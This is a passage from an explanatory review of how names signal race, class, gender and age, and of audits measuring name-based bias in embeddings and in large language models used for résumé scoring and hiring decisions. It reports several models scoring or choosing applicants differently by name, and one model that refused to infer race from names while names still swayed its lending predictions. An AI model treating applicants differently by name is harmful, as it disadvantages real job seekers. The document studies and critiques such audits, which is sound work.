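All these comparisons assume that a Black name indicates race and little else. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) tested this with 7,881 Americans recruited online. Each saw 20 names from a list of 200 and typed the race or ethnicity they associated with each one. Some respondents saw only first names, while others also saw a surname. Gaddis chose the names from New York birth records, which also recorded each mother's race and education.

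When shown only a first name, respondents identified White names as White 87.3% of the time and Black names as Black 75.0% of the time. Adding a typically Black surname raised the figure for Black names to 82.5%, and adding a typically White one lowered it to 66.5%. The next table averages over all surname conditions, and its figures for White names are lower because some appeared with Black or Hispanic surnames.

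| Type of name | White names identified as White | Black names identified as Black |
|---|---|---|
| Men's | 73.0% | 77.3% |
| Women's | 73.7% | 71.9% |
| Mothers' education in the lowest quarter | 64.0% | 91.8% |
| Middle half | 73.2% | 76.8% |
| Highest quarter | 75.7% | 59.5% |

The mother's education affected how reliably people recognised a name's race far more than the name's gender did. Among Black names, people most reliably recognised those that less educated mothers tend to choose, such as DaShawn and Tanisha. Among White names, they more reliably recognised those that more educated mothers tend to choose, though this pattern was weaker. A researcher who picks the most recognisable names for each race will therefore tend to choose lists that also differ in class.

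Connor and colleagues found a more consistent preference for higher-class people than for White people. In their study with 54 photographs, class strongly affected responses to women but had little effect on responses to men, although their other studies did not consistently repeat this. If people write about class the way they responded to it in these studies, class could explain part of the race gap in pleasantness, and how much it explains could differ between women's and men's names.

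Researchers disagree about the effect of class on real decisions. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004), résumés with White names received 50% more calls from employers than résumés with Black names. The study found little evidence that employers were inferring social class from the names. Caliskan and colleagues used the same names in two of their three race tests. But employers could judge class from the whole résumé, whereas an embedding test uses only the name.

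Class can also distort a comparison within one race. Black women named Nia or Malia tend to have more educated mothers, while Black men named DaQuan tend to have less educated ones. A test that compared names like Nia with names like DaQuan would measure gender and class together. If the White names in the same study had no such class difference, the result would look like a difference between the races.

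Lists of names can also differ in how old the people sound. Many Americans would picture Leroy as older than Jalen, though both are Black men's names. In GloVe, young people's names lie closer to pleasant words than old people's names do, so a list with more old-fashioned names would probably score as less pleasant.

Names also vary in how strongly they signal race. In the New York records, 84% of children called Latoya had Black mothers, compared with 56% of those called Keisha. If the text about people with each name has the same racial mix as the births, and only race affects the association, Keisha's static vector would show about two-thirds as much of any racial association as Latoya's. A test using names that signal race weakly could therefore give a null result even if the model had a strong racial association. In Gaddis's survey, women's names signaled race slightly less strongly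 than men's among Black names, but not among White names.

Only some Black Americans have distinctively Black names. Of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012, 18.9% had a name that Black mothers used more often than White mothers. Most had names such as Joshua or Ashley, which mothers of both races commonly chose. A name test can't detect how a model treats text about these people, because their names don't identify them as Black.

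Pairs of names such as DaQuan and Jabari could help separate race from class. About 92% of the children with each name had Black mothers, but 12.8% of the DaQuans had mothers with some college education, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris. If a model placed names like Jabari closer to pleasant words than equally frequent names like DaQuan, race alone could not explain the difference.

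## Name tests on current language models

Most companies don't release the embeddings inside their chat models, so researchers usually test these models by changing the name in a prompt and comparing the answers. The closest parallel to BERT's asymmetric results comes from GPT-3.5, the model behind early versions of ChatGPT. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had it score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They drew each applicant's work history, education and skills at random and added a name that signalled race and gender. The table compares each group with White men. Its last column assumes that employers hire everyone who scores at least 80:

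| Names | Difference in score | Difference in chance of being hired, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 |

GPT-3.5 scored women's names above men's by 0.22 points among White names and by 0.68 points among Black names. Black women's names scored 0.16 points above White women's, but Black men's names scored 0.30 points below White men's. When An and colleagues pooled men and women, these gaps nearly cancelled, leaving a race gap of 0.074 points.

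The two gender gaps differ by 0.46 points. Every difference in the table has a p-value below 0.001, so if the groups are similar in size and the résumés are independent, 0.46 is at least 4.7 standard errors from zero. But the résumés are not independent, because the same names recur across many of them, so the true number of standard errors is smaller.

GPT-3.5's scores for Black men and Black women differ three times as much as its scores for White men and White women. If a representation gap left the model with little information about the gender of Black names, it would score Black men and Black women about equally. The difference also runs in the opposite direction from BERT-base's results for bare names, where Black men's names lie closer to pleasant words than Black women's do.

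### Fourteen models and the same job applications

According to Kitahara and Yamaguchi, a later version of the résumé study found that newer models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave low scores to Black men and high scores to Black women. But most recent hiring studies don't report separate results for Black men, Black women, White men and White women.

The largest is by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applications for real US job postings. The applicants in each pair had the same gender, age, education and work history, and only their first and last names differed. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Another run compared men's and women's names within each race. The table gives the results for eight models, with asterisks for significance at the 0.05 level. Positive gaps favour White names or men's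 names, and the last column is calculated from the published counts:

| Model | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points | Black–White pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12* | +1.92* | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | −0.35 | −5.80* | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | −0.61* | −1.85* | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | −3.01* | −0.84* | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | −1.04* | −2.12* | 9.2% |
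| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | −0.67* | −0.18* | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | −1.60* | −0.67* | 5.9% |

Only GPT-3.5 favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a model answers, first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutrality. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023 in their sample, so the contrast between generations depends entirely on it.

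They also report that models favouring Black names tend to favour women's names, and they suspect a common cause. Across the 13 models with both results, the published race and gender gaps have a correlation of about 0.31. Without GPT-3.5 the correlation is −0.07, so there is no sign of a common cause in the later models.

The two studies of GPT-3.5 also found opposite gender gaps. An and colleagues found higher scores for women, while Gao and colleagues found more interviews for men. The studies used different prompts, and the scoring test was more selective. Only about 35% of résumés reached its cutoff of 80, whereas GPT-3.5 answered "yes" to 91% of the applications in the interview test. A model's gender gap in one hiring task therefore does not reliably predict its gap in another.

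Gao and colleagues' gender run includes all four groups, but they publish only the pooled gaps. The race gap of −0.14 in GPT-5.4-mini could hide opposite gaps for men and women, as the pooled figure for GPT-3.5 did. They could check this by recalculating the gaps separately for men and women from the answers they already have.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested whether the effect of race depends on gender, using stated identities instead of names. Six small open models played job seekers and rated their interest in job postings from 1 to 10. Some postings stressed diversity, and others used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". With the "cultural fit" postings, the models gave average ratings of 6.80 as Black women and 6.78 as Black men. Within each race, the gender difference was never more than 0.16 points, and the researchers found no significant interaction between race and gender. This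 is evidence against a general asymmetry in these models, but because the prompts stated race and gender directly, the test can't detect a problem with how the models represent names.

### When a Black name raises the score

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) also found a preference for Black names in hiring, but not in other judgements. Törnberg put 200 first names, 40 for each of five ethnic groups, into 211 short self-introductions, such as "Hi, I'm [name]. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Nineteen models then answered 39 yes-or-no questions, including whether the person was hireable, aggressive or self-disciplined. Each comparison paired a White name with a minority name of the same gender.

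All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points, though the gap was not significant in any single model. Eighteen of the 19 rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6.0 points, and seven of those gaps were significant. If the direction of each model's gap were an independent coin toss, all 19 would agree about once in 260,000 tries. But every model saw the same names and texts, so an oddity in those could push them all in the same direction.

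Törnberg chose the names with an embedding model. He compared the vector of each candidate name with the vectors of phrases such as "African American person", and kept the names that were most distinctive of one group. This method tends to exclude poorly represented names, because a name whose vector carries little information about race can't lie much closer to one group's phrases than to another's. The study therefore can't show how models treat the names that a representation gap would affect most.

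The method may also favour the names of famous people. The list of Black names includes Denzel, Chadwick and Aretha, names many Americans would connect with a particular Black actor or singer. Several of the Black women's names, such as Bessie, Hattie and Mable, also sound much older than Jaylen or Trevon on the men's list. Törnberg pools the genders, but anyone who used his data to compare men with women would also be comparing names that suggest different ages.

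Wei, Carvalho and Stamper (2024), in *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game*, used a similar filter. They asked models whether statements such as "Ms. Johnson is African American" were true, and kept the combinations of title and surname that each model linked most clearly to the intended race. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, identified "Mr. Bean" as White but not "Ms. Bean", probably because of the comedy character. Models trained to follow instructions refused to infer race from a name, but names still affected their predictions in a game about lending money.

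The preference for minority applicants also depends on how the prompt signals race. In another experiment, Törnberg wrote the same self-introductions in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, without naming a race. All 19 models rated the speakers of the vernacular as less hireable, by an average of 30.5 percentage points. He suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily detect, lower hiring scores for Black names. The results fit that explanation, but testing it would require comparing models before and after post-training.

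The results also depend on the job posting. When Kitahara and Yamaguchi's models acted as recruiters, they rated Black candidates 1.29 points higher than White ones for postings that stressed diversity, but only 0.09 points higher for the "cultural fit" postings.

A comparison between Black and White names can't show whether a model has raised one group's score or lowered the other's. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) distinguishes these by including a résumé with no name. One version of ChatGPT scored an underqualified résumé higher than the nameless copy only when it had a Black name. One version of Gemini scored another underqualified résumé lower than the nameless copy when it had either a man's or a woman's name. *FAIRE* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B gave the original résumé a higher average score than the versions for any racial group. One-sided effects therefore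 occur in behaviour as well as in embeddings, but they need the same direct test of the difference between groups.

### Choosing a name for a sentence

*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* tests a simpler choice. The researchers gave small open models 30 sentences with a blank, such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025", and asked which of two first names fitted best. They collected 60,000 answers from each model and estimated how several features of a name affected the choice. In the table, positive numbers mean that a feature makes a name more likely to be chosen. The numbers are log-odds, so 0.69 doubles the odds:

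| Model | Listed first | More male | Older | More popular | More typically White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 mini | 3.09 | −0.44 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.36 | −0.49 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | −0.25 | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.56 | −0.58 | 0.34 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.21 | −0.79 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

The order of the names matters most. Depending on the model, the odds of choosing the first name were 2.5 to 22 times the odds of choosing the second. Gender comes next, followed by age, popularity and race. The paper concludes that models prefer White names, but the effect is slightly reversed in Llama and Gemma. (Its methods section lists smaller versions of these two models than its results do.)

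The age effect partly reflects correct answers. Several sentences describe adults, with details such as a 45th birthday or a 20th high school reunion, and the "older" names were popular in the 1980s while the others were popular in the 2010s. The race effect is hard to interpret because the researchers varied age and gender deliberately, but race varied only by chance among names in the national top 500. Such a list contains few distinctively Black names, and the analysis doesn't estimate the effect of race separately for men and women.

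### Word associations in chat models

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted the IAT for models whose embeddings are not public. In their test of gender and careers, the model writes one of two names, such as Ben or Julia, after each word in a shuffled list about work and family. The score is

$$\text{bias}=p_{\text{work}}+p_{\text{family}}-1$$

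Here $p_{\text{work}}$ is the share of the work words that the model gives to Ben, and $p_{\text{family}}$ is the share of the family words that it gives to Julia. The score ranges from −1 to 1. (The formula that Bai and colleagues print divides by the number of words each name receives, but their worked example uses these shares.)

Like the WEAT, this score can hide a one-sided association. A model that gives every family word to Julia but divides the work words evenly would score 0.5, as would a model that follows the stereotype for three-quarters of each kind of word. Reporting the shares for family and work words separately would distinguish the two models.

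Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found significant bias on 19. In one example, GPT-4 assigned the label "black" to all eight unpleasant words and "white" to all eight pleasant words. Across the models, the bias was weaker for African names than for the label "black". May and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in older models. The colour meanings of "black" and "white" may raise the scores for the labels, since "dark" and "light" also produced very strong bias.

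*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* repeated the test on newer models with and without reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Here are the scores for race labels with pleasant and unpleasant words, and for men's and women's names with work and family words:

| Model | Race labels, without → with reasoning | Gendered names, without → with reasoning |
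|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → o3 | 1.00 → 0.23 | 0.99 → 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.00 → 0.66 | 1.00 → 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.51 → 0.47 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the scores for GPT and Claude, but not for Gemini or Llama. Claude provides the cleanest evidence because the researchers turned reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas the GPT comparison uses two different models. The Llama result is weak evidence about reasoning because the researchers prompted it to think step by step but also not to include any additional text, so it had no room to write out its steps.

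Reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the link between "cause" and unpleasant words. This suggests that reasoning mainly makes GPT and Claude apply what they learned about social stereotypes in post-training. A low score with reasoning therefore doesn't mean the association has disappeared from the model's internal vectors.

All the names in the career test, such as Ben, Paul, Julia and Emily, are common among White Americans, so the test can't show whether the stereotype is as strong for Black names. Running it once with Emily and Greg and once with Lakisha and Jamal would be a close behavioural counterpart to Lepori's comparison of women's and men's names within each race.

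### Do embedding scores predict behaviour?

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2021) compared embedding scores with bias in practical tasks across hundreds of trained models and found no correlation that held reliably across tasks and languages. Cabello et al. (2023) likewise found no correlation between association scores and fairness measures in widely used language models, and argued that the two can be independent even in principle.

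A common reply is that the two kinds of test measure different things. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, distinguish intrinsic bias, which is in a model's internal representations, from extrinsic bias, which appears when the model performs a task. Training for a task can change how a model uses an association without removing it. They also point out that the studies behind the sceptical view measured intrinsic bias only from embeddings, and argue that word associations in a model's answers may be a better measure of it.

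This reply supports using embedding tests to study what a model has learned, but not to predict how the model will treat people. Noise can also lower the correlation. If half of the variation in each of two scores is random error, their observed correlation will be only about 0.5 even if the underlying relationship is perfect.

Bai and colleagues found a moderate correlation of .36 between embedding scores and word-association scores for individual prompts. The correlation rose to .72 when they averaged the prompts within each category. Averaging removes noise, but the higher figure also reflects differences between categories, such as stronger scores for race than for religion.

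They also report that word associations predict GPT-4's decisions better than embedding scores do. In the decision task, GPT-4 wrote profiles of two people and then assigned them to different roles. It tended to recommend Black candidates for secretarial jobs and White candidates for executive ones. A one-unit rise in the word-association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7.

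That comparison favours the word-association test. GPT-4 completed the association task and the decision task in the same prompt, so its association answers could have influenced its decisions. The embeddings came from another OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-small. A fairer test would take embeddings and decisions from the same open model and run the word-association task in a separate conversation.

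GPT-4's bias also shrank when it judged one person at a time instead of choosing between two. Gao and colleagues showed models one application at a time, which may help explain why most of the models they tested favoured Black names or neither group, while GPT-4 favoured White candidates for executive jobs.

The WEAT still produces large effects in current embedding models. Kitahara and Yamaguchi applied it to 20 job postings with words such as "competitive" and 20 with words such as "collaborative", using embedding models from the Gemma and Qwen families. The "competitive" postings were closer to male words. In their recruiter test, chat models rated women 6.72 out of 10 for the "competitive" postings and 7.53 for the "collaborative" ones, while men's ratings changed less, from 6.85 to 7.11. Both tests linked the "competitive" postings more closely with men, but they used different models,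 and neither used names.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi also infer from the effect size that the "collaborative" postings lie closer to female words than to male ones, but the effect size is a relative score and can't show that.

Embeddings affect people more directly when a system uses them to rank documents. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2024 audit by Wilson and Caliskan of systems that match résumés to jobs by comparing their embeddings. The systems favored White names in 85% of comparisons, and Black men fared worst. In such a system, a change in a résumé's embedding can change the applicant's rank, and there is no later step in which post-training could correct it.

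### What it means for one applicant

Group averages can also miss effects on individuals. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no overall race gap, yet it gave different answers in 7.4% of the Black–White pairs. The differences nearly balanced out, with 871 favouring the White name and 904 the Black name.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, studied this kind of instability with names for eight groups, including Black and White men and women. Four models wrote nearly a million résumé summaries, each with three factual sentences and one assessing the applicant's fit for the job. The factual content changed little with the name, but the assessments sometimes changed a lot. For the same résumé for a chief executive job, Llama wrote "the ability to direct staff" with an Asian woman's name and "staff management" with a Black man's.

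Nghiem and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma score the applicants' fit from 1 to 10, using either the résumé, the assessment sentence alone or the full summary. The summaries in this table came from Gemma:

| Judge | Input | Applicants whose scores varied by 2 points or more across names | Pairs of names on opposite sides of a cutoff of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
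| GPT-4o-mini | Assessment sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Assessment sentence | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

The judges' scores differed systematically by race when they read the résumés. When they read only the assessment sentences, the group differences became negligible, but scores for the same applicant varied more from name to name. Scoring from the assessment sentences would therefore look fairer in an audit of group averages, even though changing the name was more likely to affect the decision.

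Some of this variation is random. Of the assessments that changed sharply with the name, 72% to 88% also changed sharply when the researchers ran the same name again with a different random seed. Some of the 7.4% in GPT-5.4-mini may also be random. Gao and colleagues treat the models' answers as deterministic, but Nghiem and colleagues note that modern systems can give slightly different answers to the same prompt even at settings meant to prevent this. Running each name twice would show how much of the 7.4% is noise.

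Suppose an embedding test finds a clear association for White women's names but none for names like Latisha. An employer can't infer from this how a chat model will score Latisha's résumé. Even without that association, the model may respond to her name as a sign of race, class or age, and its answer may change with the wording of the prompt. The result is a reason to test many names like hers on the system she will face, and to report the results for Black women separately. That test is more urgent if the system ranks applicants by their embeddings, because a difference in the vectors can then directly move her up or down the list.
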